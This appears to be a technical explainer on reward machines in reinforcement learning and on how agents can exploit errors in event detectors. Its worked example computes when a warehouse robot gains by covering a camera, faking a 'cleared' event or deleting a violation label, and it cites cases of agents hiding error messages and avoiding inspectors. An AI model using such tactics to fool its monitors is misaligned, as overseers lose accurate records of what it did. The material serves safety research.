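# Gaming the event detectors that advance a reward machine's state

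## How detected events drive a reward machine

A reward machine is a small automaton that rewards a learning agent based on which events have happened so far. *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) proposed it as a way to specify tasks that have stages and to show the agent those stages so that it learns faster. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) tidied up the definition and listed later uses in planning, robotics and teams of agents.

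At each step, a reward machine receives a list of events from a detector, which may be a few lines of code, a sensor, or an image classifier. The machine has no other access to the world. If the detector errs, the machine gives reward for events that did not happen or withholds it for events that did, and an agent that learns from this reward can learn to cause such errors.

### Rewards that need a memory

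Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The usual model of the agent's world is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a rule p(s'|s, a) for the probability of landing in state s' after action a in state s, a reward function r(s, a, s') and a discount factor γ. At each step the agent observes the state and acts, and the environment returns the next state and a numerical reward. The agent does not know p or r beforehand. It learns a policy, π(a|s), which gives the probability of each action in each state. The best policy has the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of all future rewards, each multiplied by γ^k if it is k steps ahead. At γ = 0.9, the value that Toro Icarte and colleagues use in their grid experiments, a reward of 1 ten steps ahead adds about 0.35 to the return, so the agent prefers short routes.

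A reward of the form r(s, a, s') is Markov, meaning it depends only on the current step. Many ordinary tasks do not fit that form. The standard example comes from OfficeWorld, a toy building in which an agent walks from cell to cell. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) describes a version with a 12-by-9 grid, a coffee machine at (3, 6) and an office at (4, 4). The agent observes only its own position. It must go to the coffee machine and then to the office, and it receives a reward of 1 on completion and 0 otherwise.

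Suppose an agent starts two walks at (4, 6). On one, it steps left to the coffee machine, comes back, and goes down twice to the office. On the other, it goes straight down to the office. Both walks end with the same step, from (4, 5) to (4, 4), but that step should earn 1 with coffee and 0 without it. No function of s, a and s' can return both values. A policy that depends only on s has the same problem, since at (4, 6) the right move is left before getting the coffee and down afterward.

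A designer could add a "holding coffee" flag to the environment's state by hand, but would then have to alter the environment for each new task. Alechina and Logan point out this drawback in *Lecture 2* of a series on reward machines, using a version of the task with both coffee and mail. A reward machine keeps the memory outside the environment instead.

### The machine and its labels

An event, or proposition, is a yes-or-no fact about one step, such as "the agent is at the coffee machine". The designer picks a set P of events that matter. A label is the subset of P that holds on a given step, and on most steps it is empty. Toro Icarte and colleagues build the reward machine from five parts:

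- U, a finite set of machine states;
- u₀, the machine state in which every episode starts;
- F, a set of terminal states, which end the episode (a task that never ends has none);
- δᵤ, the transition function, which takes the current machine state and a label and gives the next machine state;
- δᵣ, the reward function, which in the simple version takes the same two inputs and gives a number.

In the general version, δᵣ gives each machine state a reward function over (s, a, s'). This lets the designer add, for example, a small penalty each time a robot applies a large force to its joints. The coffee task needs only the simple version.

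The labelling function L connects the machine to the environment by assigning a label L(s, a, s') to the step from s to s' under action a. In the 2018 paper, L depended only on the state the agent had reached. The 2020 definition adds the action and the previous state, so an event can also depend on what the agent did.

At each step, the agent acts, the environment moves from s to s', and the labelling function L assigns the step a label σ. The reward machine then uses σ and its current state u to compute the reward δᵣ(u, σ) and its next state δᵤ(u, σ).

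For the coffee task two working states are enough: u₀ for "no coffee yet" and u₁ for "coffee collected". A coffee label moves the machine from u₀ to u₁ and pays nothing. An office label in u₁ ends the episode and pays 1. (OfficeWorld also contains fragile decorations; in the usual version of the task, stepping on one ends the episode with no reward.) All other labels leave the machine where it is. The successful walk produces this record:

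| Step | Label | Machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start at (4, 6) | empty | u₀ → u₀ | 0 |
| Left to (3, 6) | coffee | u₀ → u₁ | 0 |
| Right to (4, 6) | empty | u₁ → u₁ | 0 |
| Down to (4, 5) | empty | u₁ → u₁ | 0 |
| Down to (4, 4) | office | u₁ → end | 1 |

The reward comes on the fourth move, so at γ = 0.9 the return from the start is 0.9³, or 0.729. On the direct walk, the first two labels are empty and the third is office. The machine is still in u₀ when the office label arrives, so the label changes nothing and the agent earns 0.

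In OfficeWorld, the coffee event holds whenever the agent stands on the coffee machine's cell, and the designers wrote the grid's rules so that the agent then has the coffee. A physical robot, however, can stand in front of a coffee machine and leave without a cup, and a label based on position would still move its reward machine to u₁.

### Why pairs of states make the reward Markov

Suppose the agent's state is the pair (s, u) of its position and the machine state. Stepping down from (4, 5) then gives a reward of 1 when the machine is in u₁ and 0 when it is in u₀, so the two walks no longer conflict. The set of all such pairs, S × U, is the product state space. In OfficeWorld, it contains 216 pairs, from 108 positions and two working machine states.

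L determines the label from s, a and s', and the label and u together determine the reward and the next machine state, so none of these depends on anything earlier. Toro Icarte and colleagues therefore define the probability of moving from (s, u) to (s', u') under action a as p(s'|s, a) if u' = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s')), and zero otherwise. The result is an ordinary Markov decision process, in which any standard algorithm can learn a policy of the form π(a|s, u). Tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated returns for every state and action, is still guaranteed to converge to an optimal policy, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every (s, u) pair.

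A reward machine can distinguish histories that a regular expression can tell apart, which covers sequences, loops and conditions, but it cannot count without bound because its memory is finite. Even a machine with a single state can express any Markov reward.

The convergence proof requires L to assign a label to each step, but the label need not be correct. If the trainer replaces L with a faulty detector that makes the same mistake on the same step every time, the product is still a Markov decision process and Q-learning still converges, but to the policy that is best according to the faulty labels.

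### True labels, detected labels and who uses them

It therefore helps to distinguish the true labels, which are the events that really occurred, as the designer means them, from the detector's labels, which are what the hardware or software outputs. The founding papers treat the two as one. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) builds the distinction into the formal problem. In its framework, a true labelling function defines the reward, but the agent can never query it. The agent has only an "abstraction model", which works from the history of observations and actions and may be wrong or uncertain.

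A detector can miss an event that occurred, or it can report one that did not, which is a false detection. In the coffee task, if the detector misses the event at the coffee machine, the reward machine stays in u₀ and the agent gets no reward for delivering real coffee. A false detection of coffee moves the reward machine to u₁, and the agent then receives a reward of 1 for reaching the office without coffee.

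In *RM-VLM*, Parac and Ardon (2026) describe a detector by two rates for each event. The true positive rate is the probability that the detector reports the event when it holds, so the miss rate is one minus this number. The false positive rate is the probability that the detector reports the event when it does not hold. Parac and Ardon estimate both rates by comparing detected labels with true labels on recorded trajectories, and their model treats errors on different events as independent given the true label. Both rates are averages over the recorded behaviour, so they may be quite different for an agent whose policy takes it to other places, or to the same places in different proportions.

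How much harm a labelling error does depends on what uses the label. The training code may use it to give reward during learning. The policy may take the machine state as an input, and so rely on the labels for its memory. A person may also read the record of events and machine states to judge what the agent did.

In the original algorithms, the trainer and the policy use the same labels. In the Q-learning loop in the slides of Alechina and Logan, L(s, a, s') determines both the reward and the next machine state. If a detector replaces L, one false detection of coffee sends the policy to the office and also makes the trainer give the reward on arrival, so nothing in the agent's experience contradicts the error. After every real step, the faster learning method of Toro Icarte and colleagues computes what the reward and the next machine state would have been from each machine state in U, and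 trains on all of these cases. A wrong label would then enter as many training examples as the machine has states.

Li and colleagues separate the detector from the reward. They compute the reward from true labels, which they assume are available only during training, while the policy relies on the detector's output both during training and after deployment. They prove that, in this setup, replacing one detector with another does not change the agent's optimal behaviour. The detector is used only to guess the machine state, so a poor one can still mislead a policy in practice, but the policy is not rewarded for the detector's errors.

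Other recent systems also use the detector's output to determine both the reward and what the policy receives as input. In *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025), the detector's labels trigger the machine's rewards, which the trainer adds to the environment's own reward. The same labels select the description of the current sub-goal that the policy receives. Parac and Ardon use detected labels for both purposes less directly. They turn the labels into a belief, which assigns a probability to each machine state. The policy receives this belief, and the trainer rewards each step by the change in the estimated total reward the machine has given so far.

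| Work | Detector | Machine reward in training rests on | Policy's memory rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toro Icarte and colleagues | assumed perfect | true labels | true labels |
| Li and colleagues | sensor or model that may err | true labels | detected labels |
| Creus Castanver and colleagues | code written by a foundation model | detected labels | detected labels |
| Parac and Ardon | vision-language model, or a classifier trained on its labels | detected labels, through a belief | detected labels, through a belief |

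The table omits the person who inspects the machine or its logs. Parac and colleagues list human-interpretable structure among the advantages of reward machines, and Creus Castanver and colleagues let a human approve or correct a machine before the agent trains on it, which checks the specification. Someone who later finds "u₀, u₁, end" in a log is reading detected labels and needs other evidence to tell a delivered coffee from a false detection.

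When a method also learns the reward machine from recorded labels, as the method of Parac and colleagues does, errors in those labels can lead to a machine with the wrong states and transitions.

### Where detectors come from

In grid worlds, the detector is usually hand-written code that looks up the agent's cell. This code needs access to the environment's internal state, which Parac and Ardon note may be missing when the agent works from images or in the real world. Alechina and Logan suggest that labels can also come from the postconditions of actions. For example, if the agent performs "pick up the mail", the label contains "mail collected". This method assumes that the action succeeded, so the label can be wrong if it failed.

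Creus Castanver and colleagues use a foundation model, a large general-purpose model, to turn a task description into a reward machine and the Python functions that detect its events. They used GPT-4o for most of their tasks. A second model criticises the drafts over several rounds. Automating the coding saves labour, but the functions still depend on the information the environment exposes to them, and a bug in one of them will give the same wrong answer each time the agent returns to the same situation.

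Outside simulation, the detector has to work from sensor data. Li and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car at a junction. The rules for crossing can be exact, but the car has to detect pedestrians and the colour of the light using cameras and laser scanners with a noisy or blocked view. Li and colleagues include sensors, task-specific classifiers and pretrained foundation models among the possible detectors. Classifiers need training data, which people often have to label by hand.

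Vision-language models, which take images and text together, could remove that labour. Parac and Ardon give such a model a recorded episode and an event, and ask it at which time steps the event holds. They have the reward machine keep track of progress through the task because vision-language models, when scoring progress over a sequence of images, can rate an image higher merely because it comes later. Querying the model at every step of live training is impractical, so for that setting they train a smaller neural network on the model's labels to serve as the detector. This network can repeat the vision-language model's mistakes and add its own, and the agent learns from the result.

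The early work did not model detection errors. The 2018 paper introduces P as the set of relevant events "that the agent can detect", which does not allow for a difference between an event and its detection. In the conclusion of the 2020 paper, Toro Icarte and colleagues write that they assume the event detectors "work perfectly". They call this unrealistic for many real problems and say it is unclear what the next machine state should be when a detector is known to fail with some probability. In October 2026, Parac and colleagues wrote that most methods for learning reward machines still assume a perfect labelling function.

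In discussing how hard it is to specify rewards, Toro Icarte and colleagues also say in the 2020 paper that agents may find unintended ways to maximise reward, and that reward machines do not in general prevent this. They treat this problem as separate from noisy detectors. The two problems overlap when a trainer bases rewards on detected labels, because the agent can then learn to exploit the detector's errors.

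## How an agent can mislead a detector, and when it pays

To see whether an agent profits from a detector's errors, take one episode and run the same reward machine on it twice, once with the true labels and once with the detector's. Both runs start in u₀ and use the same δᵤ and δᵣ, so any difference between them comes from the labels. Let σₜ be the true label at step t and uₜ the machine state in the run on true labels. Let σ̂ₜ and ûₜ be the label and the machine state in the run on the detector's labels. The runs pay two totals:

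- the true return, G = Σ γᵗ δᵣ(uₜ, σₜ);
- the machine return, Ĝ = Σ γᵗ δᵣ(ûₜ, σ̂ₜ).

J(π) and Ĵ(π) are the averages of these totals over the episodes that a policy π produces. A trainer who bases rewards on detected labels pushes the policy toward a higher Ĵ, while the designer wants a higher J. A policy π games the detector, compared with a baseline policy π₀, when it raises the machine return at the expense of the true return:

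Ĵ(π) > Ĵ(π₀) and J(π) < J(π₀).

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) use the same pair of inequalities in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* for any proxy reward, a reward that stands in for the true one. They call the proxy and true reward "hackable" if at least one pair of policies satisfies both inequalities.

The definition needs a baseline because an imperfect detector makes the proxy return differ from the true return even when the agent does its job. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses an existing policy, such as a model of ordinary human driving, and counts optimising the proxy as reward hacking only if it leaves the true reward below what that policy achieved. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024), which studies people who rate an AI system while seeing only part of its work, uses the policy with the best possible true return.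 More policies meet the definition under this second baseline, since any shortfall from the best counts. For a detector, a practical baseline is the behaviour on which engineers measured its error rates.

If the trainer computes rewards from true labels, as Li and colleagues do, the two returns are equal during training, so no policy can satisfy the definition.

### What does not count as gaming

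Suppose a designer writes a reward machine that gives a reward of 1 for every coffee label but forgets to require the agent to reach the office. The agent will step on and off the coffee machine's cell until the episode ends. Every label is correct, so G equals Ĝ, and a better detector would change nothing. In a well-known real case, an agent in a boat-racing game circled a lagoon, hitting the same targets over and over, and lost every race. It really did hit the targets, but the designers had rewarded that instead of winning.

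Whether a case belongs here can depend on what the designer means by an event. For the robot that leaves the coffee machine without a cup, a "coffee" label based on position is a false detection if "coffee" means that the robot has coffee. If it means that the robot is at the machine, the label is correct and the reward machine rewards the wrong event. The designer has to settle the meaning before counting the detector's errors.

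Chance errors can also be harmless. If the detector in OfficeWorld misses the coffee on one visit in ten, the average machine return of a single coffee trip falls from 0.729 to 0.656, which is still higher than the return of the direct walk to the office. Suppose instead that the detector wrongly reports coffee with probability q when the agent enters the cell at (4, 5), just before the office. The direct walk then has a machine return of 0.9q, because its reward would come on the second move. At q = 0.1 this is 0.09, and the fault does no harm. Above q = 0.81, the direct walk has a higher machine return than the real coffee trip, although its true return is still 0, and an agent that learns from the machine's rewards will stop fetching coffee.

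*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) similarly distinguishes noise from corruption. Most learning methods tolerate an observed reward that is noisy but right on average. They are not protected when it is consistently too high in certain states, because the agent learns to go to those states.

The two inequalities also hold in one innocent case. If the detector misses the coffee, an agent that can see the machine state may step off the cell and back on until the label appears. One retry takes two moves and lowers that episode's true return from 0.729 to 0.590, but it raises the machine return from 0 to 0.590. The agent has wasted time to get credit for something it really did. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification and distinguish it from deceptive inflation, in which a policy appears to earn more than it does. They tell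 the two apart by the overestimation error, max(0, Ĝ − G) in the notation used here. The retry leaves this error at zero, whereas walking to the office on a false coffee label raises it. So a policy games a detector, in the sense that matters here, only if it also increases the average overestimation error.

### Avoidance, spoofing and corruption

In avoidance, an event occurs but is absent from the detected label because the agent acted where the detector would miss it. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) repeats a standard example from Amodei and colleagues, in which a cleaning robot closes its cameras because it earns reward when it sees no mess. Lang and colleagues describe an assistant that installs software and can redirect error messages so the user never sees them. A log without errors may mean that the assistant left the system alone,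 or that the installation failed and the assistant hid the message. If the person rating the work assumes that no error was hidden, training rewards the hiding.

In spoofing, the detected label contains an event that did not occur. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical self-driving car with a bug in its GPS receiver that lets it appear to be at its destination. Once the car finds the bug, it stops driving. The paper also presents a grid world in which an agent earns reward for the diamonds it observes in a goal area. The agent sees only four tiles at a time. By stepping on a special tile, it can add a fake diamond to its view, and the fake stays there as the agent moves. The agent earns the most reward by filling all four tiles with fakes and then walking to the goal area.

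In corruption, the agent alters the detector or changes its output before it reaches the reward machine. Labels can then include events that didn't happen or omit events that did, even on later steps where the agent does nothing unusual. In one hypothetical case from the 2017 paper, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward.

The boundaries between these methods are not sharp. Covering a camera alters the equipment, but the classifier still labels each image by the same rule, so it is simplest to call this avoidance when it causes a missed event. An agent may not even need to touch anything. *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the usual set-up as one in which the agent observes the world and passes its observations to the labelling function. In that set-up, an agent that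 chooses where to point its camera also chooses which events the detector can report.

Whether spoofing or avoidance is useful to the agent depends on the machine. Parac and colleagues give theirs an accepting state for success and a rejecting state for failure that the agent cannot undo. An agent can use spoofing to move such a machine to the accepting state without doing the task, and avoidance to keep it out of the rejecting state after a failure.

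The 2019 paper by Everitt and colleagues divides reward tampering into reward function tampering, where the agent changes the program that computes the reward, and input tampering, where it changes only the information that reaches that program. In a reward machine, the program is δᵤ and δᵣ and the input is the detector's labels, so all three routes are mainly input tampering. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) likewise treats a falsified report and a hidden observation as input tampering. An agent that rewrote the stored machine state or the numbers in δᵣ would be tampering with the reward function.

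A reward machine is easier to test than the detector that supplies its labels. Everitt and colleagues point out that a reward function takes a string of bits, so an engineer can query it at will. Similarly, an engineer can feed a reward machine every short sequence of labels and read off the rewards. But nobody can put the world into every possible state to see which label the detector outputs.

Avoidance does not always fit Everitt and colleagues' definition of input tampering, which requires the agent to change the relation between the world and the observation beyond an "intended range of variation". Taping a picture over a camera lens does this, but turning the camera normally does not. A robot that breaks a rule in a room that never had a camera does not change that relation at all, so they would class this as gaming a badly specified reward. It is still gaming the detector by the two-run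 definition, because the true label contains a violation and the detected label does not.

Everitt and colleagues also note that when an agent and its reward function use the same observations, an agent that fills its view with fakes loses information it may need later, which can deter it from faking. With separate sensors, this deterrent disappears. It is also weaker in a reward machine that gives reward based on detected labels. The agent still needs to see walls and doors, but the machine state that determines its reward is the detected state, û, and a policy that takes û as input receives its exact value even when the labels behind it are false.

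### A worked example

Everitt and colleagues use causal diagrams to analyse tampering. If a path leads from the agent's action through the sensor to the reward, tampering with the sensor may help the agent get reward. The diagrams can rule out such an incentive but cannot prove that one exists, because that depends on the specific probabilities and rewards.

The following numbers are invented for illustration. A warehouse robot works under a machine with two states. "Approved" pays 1 a step and "suspended" pays 0. A violation label moves the machine from approved to suspended, and a cleared label moves it back. Driving through a closed aisle is a violation. It also earns the robot 2 at once, from the environment's own reward, which the trainer adds to the machine's. If a camera detects the violation at step 0, the robot is suspended until an inspector clears it at step 5, and it loses the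 rewards of steps 1 to 5. At γ = 0.9 these are worth

0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.656 + 0.590 = 3.69.

A violation that the camera detects with probability p changes the expected machine return by 2 − 3.69p compared with obeying the rule, which is a gain when p is below 0.54. At a detection probability of 0.9, the violation lowers the expected return by 1.32, so a robot that maximises its reward stays out of the aisle.

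Suppose the robot can give up 0.5 in reward to cover the camera before it enters, which lowers the detection probability to 0.1. It then gains 2 − 0.5 − 0.37 = 1.13. Now suppose instead that detection is certain, but the robot can fake the cleared event at step 1, again giving up 0.5. It loses that step's reward, worth 0.9, and discounting reduces the 0.5 to 0.45. It is approved again from step 2 on, so it gains 2 − 0.9 − 0.45 = 0.65. If it can give up 0.5 to delete the violation label before the machine reads it, it gains 1.5.

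With true labels, every violation leads to a suspension that lasts through step 5. Both returns in the table include the environment's reward and the robot's costs.

| What the robot does | Change in machine return | Change in true return |
|---|---|---|
| Violates in view of the camera (p = 0.9) | −1.32 | −1.69 |
| Covers the camera, then violates (p = 0.1) | +1.13 | −2.19 |
| Violates, is detected, fakes "cleared" at step 1 | +0.65 | −2.14 |
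| Violates and deletes the label | +1.50 | −2.19 |

The camera's accuracy of 0.9 deters the robot only if the robot cannot change that accuracy. Covering the camera would still give the robot a net gain if doing so reduced its reward by less than 1.63.

A harsher penalty doesn't remove the incentive to mislead the detectors. If no inspector ever comes, a suspended robot loses all future rewards, worth 9. An open violation is then worthwhile only if p is below 0.22, but a violation with the camera covered still gains 0.6. A robot that fakes the cleared event still gains 0.65, because it spends one step in suspension however long the suspension would otherwise last. The sensor that detects "cleared" therefore needs as much protection as the camera. A robot that never breaks the rule gains nothing from faking clearance, because it is already approved and receives the highest reward the machine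 can give.

An agent with complete control of its labels can get no more reward from the machine than the best sequence of labels would give. In the coffee task, that sequence is coffee on the first move and office on the second, which gives a return of 0.9 instead of 0.729. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) analyses an agent that can rewire its reward. The proof assumes that the rewired reward is higher than any legitimate one, so rewiring beats every honest course of action. An agent that could alter δᵣ would be in this position, whereas one that can only falsify events has to weigh a limited gain against what it would lose by doing so.

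### Whether a designer can rule it out

Skalse and colleagues show that a detector that makes errors can rarely be guaranteed never to reward the wrong behaviour. They call a proxy reward unhackable if raising its return can never lower the true return. In one of their examples, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1, but the proxy leaves some rooms out. This proxy can stand for a detector that misses work in those rooms.

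A detector that misses only the kitchen is unhackable as long as the robot's plan is a fixed list of rooms. A plan with a higher detected score includes at least one more detected room and can lose at most the kitchen, so its true score is never lower. If the detector also misses the bedroom, cleaning only the attic gets a detected score of 1, while cleaning the other two rooms gets 0 despite being twice the work. If the robot can choose at random, even the detector that misses only the kitchen is hackable. Cleaning the attic on half of all days gets a detected score of 0.5 and a true score of 0.5, while cleaning the kitchen every day gets a detected score of 0 and a true score of 1.

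Skalse and colleagues prove that this failure is general. If an agent may use any policy, including randomized ones, a proxy is unhackable only when it ranks all policies as the true reward does, or when one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. This is because a policy's return is linear in how often it takes each action in each state. If both returns vary and their gradients point in different directions, some change in these frequencies raises one return and lowers the other. The result still holds if the agent is limited to policies that are nearly optimal or nearly deterministic. If the agent chooses from a finite set of policies, however, there is always an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward.

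The theorem covers Markov rewards. The rewards behind both returns of a reward machine are Markov if the state includes the position, the true machine state and the detected one, and if the detector's errors depend only on the current step. But an agent does not normally see the true machine state, and the theorem does not address the limit this puts on its policies. A version of the simpler argument that Skalse and colleagues give for policies with memory covers this case. Suppose the agent chooses between two plans by tossing a weighted coin at the start of each episode. If every policy is plotted as a point with J on one axis and Ĵ on the other, the agent can reach every point on the straight line between any two plans. Unless all the points fall on a single line that does not slope down, switching between some pair of policies raises one return and lowers the other.

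Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition also counts pairs of policies that training would hardly ever find, such as a pair that includes an intricate policy with a high true return and a low machine return. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that one cannot tell from hackability whether the trained policy is beneficial or harmful. Laidlaw and colleagues consider the requirement too strict to be useful. They ask only that the proxy correlate with the true reward on the states and actions that the baseline policy visits, and let the two differ by any amount elsewhere.

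Error rates measured on recorded trajectories, like those of Parac and Ardon, support this limited kind of claim. If no robot in the recordings covered a camera, the data include no labels from covered cameras, and the agreement can break down once training favours covering them.

The agent might instead learn for itself which rewards to distrust. Everitt and colleagues (2017) test this idea with the corrupt reward Markov decision process. Each state s has a true reward Ṙ(s) between 0 and 1, and a corruption function C turns it into the reward the agent observes, R̂(s) = C(s, Ṙ(s)). The agent's regret is the true reward it loses compared with the best policy for that environment.

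With no limits on the true reward function Ṙ and the corruption function C, no policy can do well in every environment. Every environment has a mirror image in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and C changes so that the observed rewards stay the same. The agent therefore behaves the same way in both, and the more true reward it earns in one, the less it earns in the other. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half the largest possible regret. The robot in the shower, for example, cannot tell whether the false reward is the one for showering or the one for baking cakes.

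Everitt and colleagues then make the problem much easier by assuming that only a few states may be corrupt, that the agent can reach every state and stay there, and that high true rewards are common. They still construct cases in which an ordinary reward maximiser has a regret per step of 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt. With ten such states, this is 0.9 out of a possible 1. An agent that treats observed reward only as evidence about true reward does just as badly. It learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it gets no evidence that a falsely high reward is false. The same paper considers a possible solution in which the agent also gets feedback about a state's reward from other states.

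A designer who knows the reward machine and has measured the detector's errors is better placed than these agents, because that knowledge limits the possible corruptions. The limits hold only while the error rates stay the same, and the warehouse robot changed one of them from 0.9 to 0.1. Lang and colleagues trace the difficulty to what the evaluator knows, showing that the gap between apparent and true return vanishes for an ideal reasoner who knows exactly which policy the agent follows. An inspector who knew that the robot covers the camera before each violation would treat a black image as a violation, whereas a detector with a fixed rule classifies it as an empty aisle.

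### Whether gaming needs intent

The two-run definition compares returns, regardless of what the agent believes or wants. Skalse and colleagues mention an electronic circuit, designed by artificial evolution, that picked up radio signals from nearby computers when it was supposed to generate its own oscillation. Nobody would say the circuit planned this, since the selection process kept whatever scored well. A table of Q-values could likewise lead the warehouse robot to mislead its detector without a plan. If the robot happens to cover the camera and then enter the aisle often enough during training, the Q-values for those actions rise above those for obeying the rule.

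Most of the literature on tampering defines it without requiring intention. Everitt and colleagues (2019) say that an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases its observed reward. They leave open what kind of reasoning this takes and borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's remark that competence often comes before comprehension. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) describes tampering as optimisation that exploits the feedback channel. Lang and colleagues define deceptive inflation through errors in the evaluator's estimate, and they contrast it with work by Ward and colleagues that makes intention part of the definition of deception.

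Intent is worth considering because it affects how gaming begins. Covering the camera lowers the robot's reward by 0.5 and gains it nothing unless a violation follows, so a simple learner has to take both actions in the right order by chance, probably many times. Its early attempts leave a record that an engineer could notice. An agent that can predict what the camera will detect could work out the same plan without trying it first. Everitt and colleagues expect tampering to matter mainly for systems capable enough to make use of it, and the capabilities they consider relevant include better planning and better prediction in unfamiliar environments. An engineer cannot tell the two kinds of agent apart from the labels alone, because both produce the same black images and the same unbroken run of approved steps.

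## Why one wrong label can keep paying

Once the camera misses the warehouse robot's violation, the robot earns its approved reward on every later step without having to cause another error, because the machine's state stores the result of the first one. Under a Markov reward, which depends only on the current step, the robot would need a new error each time. Reward machines therefore seem to have a weakness that Markov rewards lack, though the arithmetic supports this only for some machines.

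### What one error is worth

Suppose the detector mislabels step 0 and labels every later step correctly. Under a Markov reward computed from the labels, the error changes the reward on step 0 by some amount D. Each later reward depends on the label for its own step, which is correct, so the return changes by at most D.

In a reward machine, the wrong label can also send the machine to the wrong state. If that state pays D more than the right one on each of the next T steps, the error adds

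Dγ + Dγ² + … + Dγ^T = D·γ(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ)

to the machine return. With D = 1 and γ = 0.9, this is 3.69 for T = 5, the amount the warehouse robot loses in a suspension, and 9 if no event ever corrects the state. At γ = 0.99 the limit is 99, so the difference between the two kinds of reward grows as the agent gives more weight to the future.

The error ends when a label takes the machine to the same state from both the wrong state and the right one. In the warehouse, a detected violation ends the error because it leaves the machine suspended whichever state it was in. A new episode also ends the error by returning the machine to u₀, but a task that never ends has no new episodes.

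If a correcting event arrives with probability c on each step, the machine is still in the wrong state on step k with probability (1 − c)^(k−1), so the expected value of the error is Dγ/(1 − γ(1 − c)). The last column of the table shows the long-run fraction of time a machine spends in the wrong state if a false label moves it there with probability 0.01 on each step.

| Chance of a correcting event per step | Value of one wrong label (D = 1, γ = 0.9) | Share of time in the wrong state |
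|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 4.74 | 9% |
| 0.01 | 8.26 | 50% |
| 0 | 9.00 | 100% |

The agent's own behaviour affects c. The agent gets more reward if it avoids anything that would correct the machine, such as an inspector, after a false label that helps it, and seeks a correction after one that harms it. With a well-trained agent, helpful errors should therefore last longer than harmful ones.

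The formula applies to a machine that gives a reward on every step. In the coffee task, a false coffee label also persists, but it leads to only one reward, on arrival at the office. Suppose the agent receives the false label on entering (4, 5). The office is one move away, so the best machine return from there is 1. Without the label, the agent would have to go back for the coffee and reach the office on its fifth move, for a return of 0.656. Measured from the step that produced the label, the error is worth 0.9 × (1 − 0.656), or 0.31. A Markov reward of 1 for each coffee label would have given the agent more for the same error.

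A reward machine whose states form a loop can also limit how much unearned reward one false label brings. Toro Icarte and colleagues give a simulated cheetah-like robot a reward of 1000 for each lap between two points, A and B. A false "A" label while the robot stands at B could complete a lap without the robot returning to A, but the robot would need another false label to do the same on the next lap.

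A wrong machine state can mislead the policy as well as the reward. The thesis *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of an agent that presses a button in one room to make a cookie appear in another, out of sight. If the machine wrongly registers a button press, the policy sends the agent toward a cookie that does not exist, and the agent stays stuck there "ad infinitum". Each step before the agent reaches the cookie gives a reward of −0.1. At γ = 0.9, the discounted total over endless steps is −1, equal in size to the cookie's reward of 1. For a similar reason, the method in *RM-VLM* tracks a belief instead of following a single machine state, which can seriously degrade a policy when labels are noisy.

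### How chance errors add up

Suppose a detector falsely reports a violation on each step with an independent probability of 1%, and a single report puts the machine in a state it cannot leave. An agent that never breaks the rule still has a 63% chance of ending up in that state within 100 steps (1 − 0.99^100). Half of all runs fail within 69 steps. The cheetah-like robot's episodes last up to 1,000 steps, and only about 4 in 100,000 runs of that length would avoid failure. To keep the risk at 5% over 1,000 steps, the detector could make a false report only about once in 19,500 steps.

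The same detector's errors distort a Markov reward much less than a reward machine's. Suppose the Markov reward gives 1 on each step without a violation label, while the machine gives 1 on each step until the first such label. At γ = 0.99, an agent that always obeys the rule should get a return of 100. Its expected return is 99 under the Markov reward and 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50, under the machine.

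This loss gives even an obedient agent a reason to interfere with the camera. If covering the lens stops the false reports, the agent's expected machine return rises from 50 to almost 100. This is not gaming by the two-run definition, because the agent only gets credit for behaviour that was actually good. But the covered camera would also miss any later violation.

A classifier often repeats a mistake while the agent looks at the same scene, so its errors come in bursts. For a given average error rate, assuming that errors are independent therefore underestimates the chance that a run has none.

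### How the machine's shape matters

Engineers who monitor running software face a similar problem. In runtime verification, a monitor reads a program's event stream and gives a verdict once the events prove or refute a property, such as "the program never reads a closed file". *Optimal Runtime Verification of Finite State Properties over Lossy Event Streams* (2020) points out that a monitor that treats an incomplete stream as complete may miss a violation or report one that never happened.

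*A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) describes four basic errors, in which the channel drops an item from the stream, replaces it, repeats it or swaps it with its neighbour. In the coffee task, a repeated coffee label does no harm because the machine is already in u₁. If the channel swaps consecutive coffee and office labels, the agent loses its reward. A miss and a false detection both count as replacements, since the detector still outputs one label per step.

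A property is immune to a kind of error if such an error never changes the verdict. Kauffman, Havelund and Fischmeister show in *What Can We Monitor Over Unreliable Channels?* that immunity to one error is equivalent to immunity to any number of them. No useful reward machine can be immune to arbitrary label replacements. If two label sequences of the same length lead to different verdicts, changing one label at a time turns the first into the second, and at least one of those changes must alter the verdict. So if the verdict depends on the labels at all, there is some history in which one wrong label changes it.

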